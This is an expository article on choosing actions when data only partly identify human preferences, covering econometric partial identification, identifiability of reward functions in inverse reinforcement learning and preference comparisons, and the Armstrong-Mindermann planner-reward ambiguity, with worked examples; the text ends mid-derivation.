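# Choosing actions when human preferences are only partially identified from data

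## What does it mean that data only partly reveal what people want?

An agent that acts for other people needs to know what they want, and usually has to infer this from what they do. A health service infers how patients weigh side effects from the treatments they accept, and developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Often, several different preferences would have produced exactly the same behaviour, so the data can't show which one people hold. Econometricians call this partial identification. The data and the assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a set of values, called the identified set, and more data of the same kind would not reduce the set to one value.

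The agent still has to act when the data are consistent with more than one preference. If one action is best under every preference in the identified set, the remaining uncertainty does not affect the choice. The choice is harder when preferences in the set favour different actions. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, including minimax regret, maximin and maximizing expected welfare. The action each rule recommends depends on which preferences the data leave possible.

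### Imprecision and identification

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, distinguished two obstacles to learning an unknown quantity by splitting inference into two steps. The first step goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them. A small sample gives only a rough picture of that distribution, but this statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows. The second step goes from the distribution to the behaviour behind it. To study the second step alone, Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knew the distribution perfectly, as if from infinitely many observations. If something about the behaviour would still be unknown, the researcher has an identification problem.

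Koopmans's first example is a market. Each period's price and quantity lie where the demand line crosses the supply line, and both lines shift from period to period for reasons nobody observes. The researcher wants to know the slope of the demand line but sees only the crossing points. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows both true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. The fake equation has the right form, and it fits every observation that the true pair fits because it follows from them. As long as the fake demand line slopes downwards and the fake supply line slopes upwards, no number of observations can show that they are fake.

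Now suppose the good is a crop and the researcher also records rainfall, which affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture of the two equations would include rainfall, and the true demand equation does not, so the researcher can recover demand if rain does affect the harvest, but still cannot recover supply. Recovering demand took both a new kind of observation and an assumption about it. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* states the general rule that more of the same data cannot solve an identification problem, and only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can ease it.

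The econometrician Charles Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that researchers treated identification as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century. Either the data and assumptions fixed a quantity exactly, or the researcher added assumptions until they did. Since around 1990, Manski has studied the cases in between, where the data and assumptions only narrow a quantity to a range. A survey with missing answers is a simple example. Suppose a fifth of the people sampled do not reply, and half of those who do reply say yes. If nothing is known about how the rest would answer, the share of the population that would say yes lies anywhere from 40% to 60%. Doubling the size of the survey would not narrow this range, because the number of missing replies would double too.

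### Brief answers or full answers

Preferences can be missing from data in much the same way. A hypothetical assistant must give each of many users either brief or full answers, and it has no information that distinguishes one user from another. Its developers have run a trial that randomly assigned each user a default style, which stays in force unless the user changes it. In the trial, 40% of users switched to full answers when brief was the default, and 65% kept full answers when full was the default. These percentages come from *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018), which uses them for customers deciding whether a company may use their data.

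Goldin and Reck show what such figures imply under two further assumptions. The first is that a person who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option. The second is that nobody would choose full answers when brief is the default and brief answers when full is the default. The 40% who switch away from a brief default would therefore also keep a full one, so they prefer full answers. By the same reasoning, the 35% who switch away from a full default prefer brief answers. The remaining 25% accept either default.

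Write *f* for the fraction of these default-followers who would be better off with full answers. The share of all users who prefer full answers is then

*s* = 0.40 + 0.25*f*.

Since *f* can be anything from 0 to 1, *s* lies between 0.40 and 0.65, and this interval is the identified set.

To choose between the styles, the assistant also needs a measure of how good each result would be. Welfare is that measure: the quantity the decision maker wants to be as high as possible, here the average benefit per user. Let a user gain 20 units from the preferred style and nothing from the other. Full answers for everyone then yield 20*s* units per user, and brief answers for everyone yield 20(1 − *s*). The welfare contrast, the welfare from one action minus the welfare from the alternative, is

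20*s* − 20(1 − *s*) = 20(2*s* − 1).

Full answers do worse than brief ones by 4 units per user at *s* = 0.40, and better by 6 units at *s* = 0.65. Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that, for any choice between two treatments, the sign of this difference determines which one is better for a planner who wants the highest average welfare. Here, full answers are better if more than 40% of the default-followers would prefer them, and brief answers are better if fewer would.

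A larger trial would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but it would not determine the sign of the contrast. Suppose the first trial enrolled 1,000 users, half under each default. The sampling error in each percentage would be about four points in either direction. With a million more users, it would fall below a fifth of a point, and the developers would know almost exactly that the two figures are 40% and 65%. But default-followers accept either default whatever they prefer, so the figures would be the same whether 20% or 80% of them prefer full answers. If 20% do, *s* is 0.45 and full answers lose by 2 units per user. If 80% do, *s* is 0.60 and full answers win by 4.

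### States, dominated actions and ambiguity

Decision theorists call each possibility that the decision maker has not ruled out a state of nature. In the example, "45% of users prefer full answers" is one state and "60% do" is another, and the set of all such states is the identified set. Some actions can be ruled out without knowing more about the state. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. For example, full answers yield at least 8 units on average in every state in the identified set, so they would dominate a middling style of answer worth 5 units to every user. Brief and full answers do not dominate each other. Each is better in some states, so no action is best in all of them.

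Unlike a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, the developers have no odds for the tastes of people whose choices only follow the default. Uncertainty for which the decision maker has no credible probabilities is called ambiguity. *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity* (Manski, 2000) took the term from Daniel Ellsberg and connected identification problems with decision theory. Papers on reward learning often use "ambiguity" for the identification problem itself, but a decision maker can face an identification problem and still have credible probabilities.

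### Reward functions and policies

Reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from human behaviour, describes preferences in more detail than a single share *s* does. It uses a reward function, which measures how good each event or outcome is for the person the agent serves. Formally, the function usually assigns a number to every triple of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, which may involve chance. Two examples are "always answer in full" and "answer in full when the question is about medicine, otherwise toss a coin". The agent learns a reward function mainly to find a policy that scores well on it.

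*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that several reward functions often fit the same source of data, even when the data are unlimited. For example, if two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations by that expert can tell them apart. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, call the set of reward functions that fit the data (the identified set) the feasible reward set. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea to settings with several players, each with their own feasible set.

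Skalse and colleagues add that the ambiguity matters only if the reward functions compatible with the data lead to different results in use. If the trial had put *s* between 0.55 and 0.65, the developers would still not know the exact share, but the choice would be easy because full answers would be better at every value in that range.

The comparisons that developers collect to train language models have a similar gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds that a person picks one answer over another as a default tendency plus the person's attention times the difference in reward. An even split of votes can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the observed choice frequencies exactly, given suitable default tendencies. The proof makes the permissive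 assumption that the default tendency can differ freely from one pair of answers to the next. Without default tendencies, the proposed rewards would at least have to agree with the majority in every pair. Still, Xing concludes that without further restrictions, neither a larger reward model, nor more votes of the same kind, nor a prior (a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data) can recover the true rewards. A prior over the tastes of the default-followers would give the assistant an answer, but later choices of the same kind would not correct it.

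### What stronger assumptions cost

Stronger assumptions can shrink the identified set when more data will not. But Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." He offers this as a caution and gives no formula for measuring credibility. The running example shows the trade-off, since each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds to them.

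| Assumptions | Share who prefer full answers | Contrast of full over brief, per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing links choices to preferences | 0 to 1 | −20 to +20 |
| Chance assigns the defaults, and a choice that would be the same under both reveals a preference | 0.05 to 1 | −18 to +20 |
| Nobody chooses against both defaults | 0.40 to 0.65 | −4 to +6 |
| Default-followers have the same tastes as everybody else | about 0.53 | about +1.3 |

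The second row is so wide because it lacks the assumption that rules out contrarians. All of the 35% who turned down a full default might reject any default, and then only 5% of users would have shown a steady preference for full answers. The last row, the only one that determines the sign, is based only on users whose choices do not depend on the default. Of these, 40 in every 75 prefer full answers, and the final assumption extends that ratio to everyone.

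The assumption in this row is also the hardest to believe. Goldin and Reck expect it to fail in many applications, for instance because people override a default when much is at stake for them, and the stakes may differ between those who prefer one option and those who prefer the other.

Simplicity is a weak reason to prefer the last row, although scientists have long used Occam's razor to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Manski quotes Richard Swinburne's stronger view that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is the one most likely to be true. He replies that "simplicity" is vague and that he knows of no serious foundation for that belief. The assistant's case illustrates the vagueness. "People who follow defaults are like everybody else" is a simple explanation, but so is "people who cannot be bothered to change a setting cannot be bothered to read long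 answers", which puts *s* at 0.40 and makes brief answers better by 4 units. Preferring the simpler hypothesis might be useful where it goes on to predict new observations better, but these two explanations predict the same choices in every future trial of this kind.

Assuming that people who follow a default share the tastes of everyone else can lead to the wrong advice, as one experiment suggests. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reanalysed a study in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. When the default was no appointment, 34.2% declined, compared with 30.3% when the default was to keep an existing appointment. A third group had no default, and 33.5% of them declined, which gives a benchmark that most studies of defaults lack. The assumption predicts 31.5%, and this two-point error is enough to reverse the advice about which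 default to choose. By the benchmark, about four fifths of the people whose answers depended on the default preferred to stay unvaccinated, so the no-appointment default suited more of them. The assumption implies that most of them wanted the vaccine, so it favours the appointment default. With some 200 people in each group, gaps of a few points are well within sampling error, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not measure it reliably.

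Manski's alternative is to keep every state that the data and credible assumptions allow, and to choose an action with a rule designed for that situation. He concedes that some will find one consequence unappealing: when no action dominates the others, the decision maker can defend the choice as reasonable but cannot call it optimal. Someone who accepts the last row of the table can call full answers optimal, but that claim is only as well supported as the guess about the quarter of users who never touched the setting.

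## What can choices reveal when we know how people choose?

The trial of default styles was hard to interpret because nobody knew how the default-followers' tastes affected their choices. Suppose instead that the agent can observe unlimited choices and has a correct behavioural model, which is the rule that turns a person's preferences into observed choices, including mistaken ones. This removes the ambiguity that comes from unknown mistakes and beliefs, but several preferences usually still fit the same behaviour.

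### Hours of work under a new tax

Economists face this problem when they predict how people respond to income tax. A higher tax makes an hour of work pay less, which is a reason to work less, but it also leaves the worker poorer, which is a reason to work more. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, asks what a person's current hours imply about her hours under a different tax. He assumes only that people prefer more income and more leisure, and that they choose the combination they like best.

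In his example, a flat tax replaces a progressive one. The progressive tax is 15% of the first $50,000 of income and 25% of the rest, and the flat tax is 20% of all income. Someone who earns $100,000 pays $20,000 under either tax. The flat tax is higher for people who earn less than that and lower for people who earn more.

Consider a person who could earn $150,000 by working full time and who now works 80% of full time. She earns $120,000 and keeps $95,000. With the same hours under the flat tax she would keep $96,000. Half-time work would leave her $61,250 under the progressive tax and $60,000 under the flat one. Three comparisons show that the flat tax would not lead her to work half time:

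- She prefers 80% time with $96,000 to 80% time with $95,000, because more income is better.
- She prefers 80% time with $95,000 to half time with $61,250, because she could have had the second and chose the first.
- She prefers half time with $61,250 to half time with $60,000, again because more income is better.

The same argument rules out anything below two thirds of full time, the point at which she would earn $100,000. She would gain from the change, since she could keep her hours and pay less tax. But she might choose any hours between two thirds and full time, so we cannot tell whether she would work more or less than now. If she were working half time today, we could not infer either her hours under the flat tax or whether she would be better off. Someone whose full-time wage is below $100,000 would certainly lose from the flat tax, but again we could not infer from her present hours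 how much she would work under it.

Manski also counted how many preference rankings the assumption that more is better would exclude. He took people with full-time wages of $150,000 or $500,000 who could work full time or half time under either tax, which gives eight combinations of income and leisure. There are 40,320 ways to rank these combinations, and only 53 fit the assumption. Those 53 still differ in how much income makes up for lost leisure, which a tax forecast depends on.

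Most empirical studies of labour supply assume much more, usually that hours always move in one direction as take-home pay rises and that everyone in a broad demographic group responds alike. Recent studies largely find that higher taxes reduce work, but Manski suspects that this agreement may come from the models. He notes that the opposite view prevailed early in the twentieth century. He recommends collecting richer data, such as observations of the same person choosing under several wages or tax schedules.

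### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Reward learning deals with longer chains of choices, in which each action affects the situations that come later. The simplest behavioural model says that the demonstrator acts optimally, which means that her policy earns the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now has weight *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>. Write *J*(*π*; *r*) for the expected total that policy *π* earns under reward function *r*. If the demonstrator follows policy *π*<sub>E</sub>, the feasible reward set contains every *r* for which

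*J*(*π*<sub>E</sub>; *r*) = max<sub>*π*</sub> *J*(*π*; *r*).

A reward function that gives every event the same value always belongs to this set when all courses of action last equally long, because every policy is then optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an explicit formula for the rest of the set. In its discounted form, a reward function is feasible exactly when it can take the form

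*r*(*s*, *a*) = −*A*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*) − *γ* E[*V*(*s*′)],

where *s* is the present situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the next situation. The term *A* is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for actions she never takes. Her behaviour shows that the neglected actions are no better than the chosen ones, but not how much worse they are. The function *V* can be anything, within whatever limits the researcher has set on the size of rewards.

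The terms in *V* are an example of potential shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves optimal behaviour as it was. Potential shaping assigns a number *Φ*(*s*) to each situation and turns a reward function *R*<sub>1</sub> into

*R*<sub>2</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*).

Suppose a commuter can walk to work directly or by way of a café. Let *γ* be 0.9, and let *Φ* be 5 for the café and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 4.5 to the reward for entering the café and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving it. She leaves one step after she enters, so the 5 is discounted to 4.5 and the two changes cancel. We therefore cannot tell from her route whether she enjoys arriving at the café and hates leaving it, or is indifferent to both. Over a whole course of events, shaping changes the discounted total only by −*Φ* of the starting situation, which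 is the same for every policy.

Choices can also leave unclear how rewards depend on chance. Suppose a traveller boards a ferry that is equally likely to dock at a northern or a southern port. If the northern port is worth 10 to her and the southern one −6, the trip is worth 2 on average. It is also worth 2 if the values are swapped. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S*′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next situations while keeping the average for each action the same.

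Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best action unchanged but changes the size of losses. If the rewards double, so does the regret from a wrong action, which is the welfare lost compared with the best action. Scale therefore matters to an agent that compares possible losses under several reward functions, but not to one that needs only the best policy for a single known reward function.

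### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues cite Manski's work on partial identification as a precedent for describing every possibility consistent with the data. Their framework also gives an exact test of when the ambiguity matters. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that reward function *R* would generate in unlimited supply, and let *g*(*R*) be what the agent wants to work out, such as the best policy. No amount of this data can distinguish reward functions with the same *f*. The ambiguity is harmless if such reward functions always have the same *g*, meaning that *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*R*<sub>2</sub>) always implies *g*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *g*(*R*<sub>2</sub>). The trial of brief and full answers fails this test because some reward functions with the same *f* differ in *g*.

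The test gives different results for the four common kinds of data below. Two of these cases assume Boltzmann noise, a standard model of mistakes in which a person usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
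|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations, showing every optimal action in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
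| Boltzmann comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only changes to the rewards of impossible events | Yes |

Noisy data reveal more than perfect data because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much better one action is than another. A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses action *a* in situation *s* with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the expected total reward from taking *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, and *β* measures how reliable she is. With two actions and *β* = 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and about 88% of the time if it is better by 2. A perfect demonstrator would pick it every time in both cases. But the agent has to know *β* to infer the difference in value from these frequencies, because a person with twice the rewards and half the reliability would behave in the same way.

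*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which noiseless comparisons fail to identify the better action. A safe action yields 0, while a risky one has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of a win. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the win is worth 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. Someone who compares outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, because she ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss.

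The bottom row of the table holds only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and people compare stretches of different lengths, including a single step with nothing at all. Xing's result about unknown default tendencies shows how much can go wrong when the noise has a different form. Knox and colleagues study the more usual design, in which both stretches have the same length. If every step then becomes better by the same amount, both totals rise equally and the votes stay the same, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the two versions. This is serious when a task can end early. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points per step turns the penalty into a gain of 1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal for as long as possible.

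All of this assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the total reward within it. Knox and colleagues doubt that they do. In one of their illustrations, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car has escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total so far, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. The authors propose that people judge a stretch by its regret, here the total amount by which each action in it falls short of the best available one:

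P(first preferred to second) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first).

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, and a difference of zero gives one half. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, with or without noise. In the gamble, someone who knows the win is worth 11 prefers the risky action even when it happens to lose, so we can tell from her answers which action is better.

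The proof assumes that people judge decisions and disregard luck. It also assumes that they can recognize optimal behaviour, which is least plausible for tasks they do not understand well. Some evidence supports the regret model. The team collected comparisons from online workers who watched a vehicle make deliveries on a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the model based on totals, and it tended to produce better policies. But people can easily see what the vehicle should have done in this task.

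### A new environment

If the agent only needs a best policy for a single environment, most of the ambiguity in demonstrations is harmless. It can cause harm when the agent uses the learned reward in a different environment. Suppose the ferry now docks at the northern port 90% of the time. The traveller's earlier trips fit two possibilities: she values the northern port at 10 and the southern one at −6, or the reverse. In the first case, the trip is worth 8.4 and she should go. In the second, it is worth −4.4 and she should stay at home.

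Skalse and colleagues prove a far-reaching version of this. If the reward may depend on the next situation and the data cannot detect redistribution, then the learned reward for any action whose outcome odds have changed could have any average value in the new environment. Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because it preserves the best policies in every environment.

Many researchers let the reward depend only on the situation and the action. That removes redistribution, but it makes shaping unsafe when the odds of reaching each next situation change. The shaping term for the next situation becomes an average based on the old odds, so the terms no longer cancel under the new ones. For noisy demonstrators in a fixed environment, the reward is known only up to shaping and changes to events that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result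 from small, finite problems to much more general spaces of situations and actions.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two situations and two actions. In terms of the assistant, suppose that a user sees either a brief or a full answer and then presses one of two buttons. The next answer is brief with a probability of 75% whichever button she presses. A user who loves full answers will therefore press the buttons in the same way as one who hates them, so a reward function and its exact opposite fit the data equally well.

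In the new version, the answer after a brief one is always full, but after a full answer, one button brings a brief answer and the other brings another full one. If the user likes full answers, an agent with the right reward gives her only full answers after the first one. An agent with the opposite reward chooses a brief answer after every full one, so the answers alternate and she gets full ones only half the time.

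Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity if the two environments differ enough. A shaping change that is invisible in one is then visible in the other, and only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. The condition is that

rank[*E* − *γP*<sub>0</sub>, *E* − *γP*<sub>1</sub>] = 2*n* − 1,

where *n* is the number of situations, the matrices *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> hold the odds of each next situation in the two environments, and *E* matches each situation-action pair to its situation. Each environment has *n* independent shaping changes that its data cannot detect. Together they span 2*n* − 1 dimensions exactly when the constant is the only change they share.

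Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that demonstrations may not identify the reward in practice even when this condition holds. In the button example, they add a second environment in which one button has a slight effect. The condition then holds no matter how slight the effect is, so unlimited data would identify the reward up to a constant. But the opposite reward fits almost as well, and a finite set of demonstrations may not rule it out. They suggest measuring how different the environments are instead of checking only whether they differ.

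The choice of environments also affects how many demonstrations are needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert gives each demonstration. Their algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. No number of demonstrations can reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

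### Less skilled demonstrators and the cost of estimation

Watching people who do a task less well can also narrow the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of racing teams, which can observe amateurs and test drivers as well as professionals. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best driver takes one line through a corner while a weaker driver takes another. The best driver's choice shows that her line is at least as good, so the difference in reward could be anything from 0 to 1. If the team also knows that the weaker driver loses at most 0.1 in total by driving as she does, the difference is at most 0.1, though the team still does not know the reward function.

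This works only if the weaker driver behaves differently from the best one, since a perfect imitator adds no information. The team also needs a useful bound on the performance gap. The demonstrations do not supply one, and Poiani and colleagues assume that it comes from elsewhere.

Estimating the feasible set takes data of its own. Metelli and colleagues prove that when a learner can query the environment and the expert in any situation, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to

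(*H*<sup>3</sup>*SA* / *ε*<sup>2</sup>)(log(1/*δ*) + *S*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of situations, *A* the number of actions, *ε* the permitted error and *δ* the permitted chance of failure. Simply sampling everything equally often comes close to this minimum. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples.

Extra assumptions about the reward can make the estimated set of possible rewards very sensitive to small errors in the data. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the reward is assumed to depend only on the situation, and the expert's action leads to either of two outcomes with probability near one half. A tiny error in estimating that probability can reverse the inferred preference between the outcomes. Without that assumption, small errors in the data cause only small errors in the estimated set.

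For problems with very many situations, such as driving, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that a learner cannot estimate the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions. They replace the yes-or-no question of membership with a score, the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum under a proposed reward function:

max<sub>*π*</sub> *J*(*π*; *r*) − *J*(*π*<sub>E</sub>; *r*).

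A score of zero means that the reward function is in the feasible set, and a small score means that it nearly fits. The learner can estimate this score for a proposed reward function without describing the whole set, but doing so does not give it a list of all the feasible reward functions.

### People who discount the future unevenly

The results so far use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *t* steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), so the first step of delay reduces the weight most. Someone who discounts this way can change her mind merely because time has passed.

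*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits, and *k* is 1. Before a person buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. In Skalse and Abate's terms, a resolute person keeps to the original plan, a naïve person buys the membership and never uses it, and a sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and does not buy.

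Even if the agent knows that someone is naïve and knows exactly how she discounts, her behaviour may still not determine which advice the agent should give, as a variation on these numbers shows.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
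| Value of exercising, as she sees it at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising at the gym with exponential discounting, *γ* = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

In both columns she buys the membership and then goes home. Even if she chose with Boltzmann noise, she would make each choice equally often in both columns, because the values that determine those frequencies are the same. But an adviser who weighs the future more consistently would tell her to exercise under the first reward function and to go home under the second.

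Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in almost every environment of bounded length. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the two ways of discounting give the first step of delay the same relative weight. In the gym example, the advice still depends on the reward function if the adviser avoids exponential discounting and instead adopts the plan the person herself would have made at the start. The person should exercise under the first reward function, but buy the membership and leave it unused under the second.

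## What can choices reveal when some of them may be mistakes?

Every result in the previous section depends on the agent having a correct model of human behaviour. In practice, people forget things, misjudge odds and keep whatever option came first, and the agent has no reliable list of these habits. It has to infer both what people want and how they go wrong from the same behaviour. Without an outside assumption about one of these, the agent can learn nothing about the other, even if it knows the behaviour completely.

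### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the behavioural model a planner. It is a function *p* that takes a person's reward function *R* and returns the policy they follow, *π* = *p*(*R*), so it contains all of their skills, biases and oversights. Armstrong and Mindermann make the agent's task as easy as they can by assuming it knows *π* perfectly, and then ask which pairs (*p*, *R*) would produce *π*.

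If the human's planner is unknown, every reward function is compatible with the observed policy *π*. For any reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that returns *π* whatever reward it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*, so the agent's observations cannot rule out the pair (*p*, *R*). Demonstrations from a second environment remove much of the ambiguity when the behavioural model is known, but they need not help when it is unknown.

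Three of the pairs are very simple. The table applies them to a user who always picks brief answers.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She likes brief answers and gets them |
| Perfect minimizer: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes brief answers and always picks them |
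| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She has no preference and picks brief answers anyway |

An agent that takes all these possibilities seriously cannot guarantee itself low regret, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The agent's regret under *R* plus its regret under −*R* always equals the gap between the best and the worst policy for *R*, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more.

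### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Results of this kind usually stop mattering once we assume that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying *p* to *R* gives the policy in one step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

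The same method gives an opposite for every plausible pair of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before passing it to *p*. Then (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*), and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. Preferring simpler programs therefore does little to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

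Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the result about opposites does not depend on it. Their evidence for the conjecture is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, which suggests that the policy alone does not settle the matter.

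Program length depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. A language could be designed to give the right pair a program one character long, but we would already have to know which pair is right to design it. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the simple pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would admit mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

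### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Only the two remaining tens can beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and is relying on the odds, which favour her. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Either reward function can explain her call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

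We could learn more about what Alice wants by observing how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this in a follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but points out that such evidence counts only because we already assume a good deal about people. An Alice who wants to lose to Bob could still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. She would be consistent, but we would not recognize her as human. Armstrong calls the general problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since people already share many assumptions about one another's motives and mistakes, and an agent could learn and use these. The paper calls them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone cannot supply them.

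Readers of the essay objected that finding the assumptions people make about each other is no easier than finding their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either was impossible. One approach would be to look inside the decision process, which could distinguish two programs that play the same hand identically even though one estimates the chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. This requires working out what each part of the process represents, which is hard even for a program, and one reader doubted that neuroscience could do it for a brain any time soon.

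We can exclude many of the strange candidates with the much weaker assumption that Alice usually picks the option she prefers when she has seen Bob's cards. This rules out the Alice who wants to lose but always plays to win. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2024) considers a similar condition, that whichever of two options people prefer, they choose it at least half the time.

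No published study applies this condition to a trial like the one of brief and full answers, but the bounds are easy to calculate. When brief was the default, 40% of users chose full answers. If at least half of those who prefer full answers chose them, at most 80% of users prefer them. When full was the default, 35% chose brief answers, so by the same reasoning at most 70% prefer them. The share *s* who prefer full answers therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.80. The condition may not hold, though, because a strong enough default could lead most people to accept the style they like less.

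### Choices that change with the default

Goldin and Reck look for errors in choices that change when only the default changes, rather than assuming a limit on how often people err. They assume that choices that stay the same under either default reveal preferences, and that nobody chooses against both defaults. Together, these assumptions imply that *s* is between 0.40 and 0.65. The second assumption can fail, because some users may distrust whatever a company preselects and switch away from it every time.

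Let *d* be the share of these contrarians. They choose full answers when brief is the default, so they account for part of the 40% who did so. They also account for part of the 35% who chose brief answers when full was the default. That leaves the following shares:

| Type of user | Share of all users |
|---|---|
| Chooses full answers under either default | 0.40 − *d* |
| Chooses brief answers under either default | 0.35 − *d* |
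| Follows the default | 0.25 + *d* |
| Chooses against the default | *d* |

Only the first two types reveal what they prefer. If everyone in the last two rows prefers brief answers, *s* is 0.40 − *d*. If they all prefer full answers, it is 0.65 + *d*. So the identified set is

0.40 − *d* ≤ *s* ≤ 0.65 + *d*,

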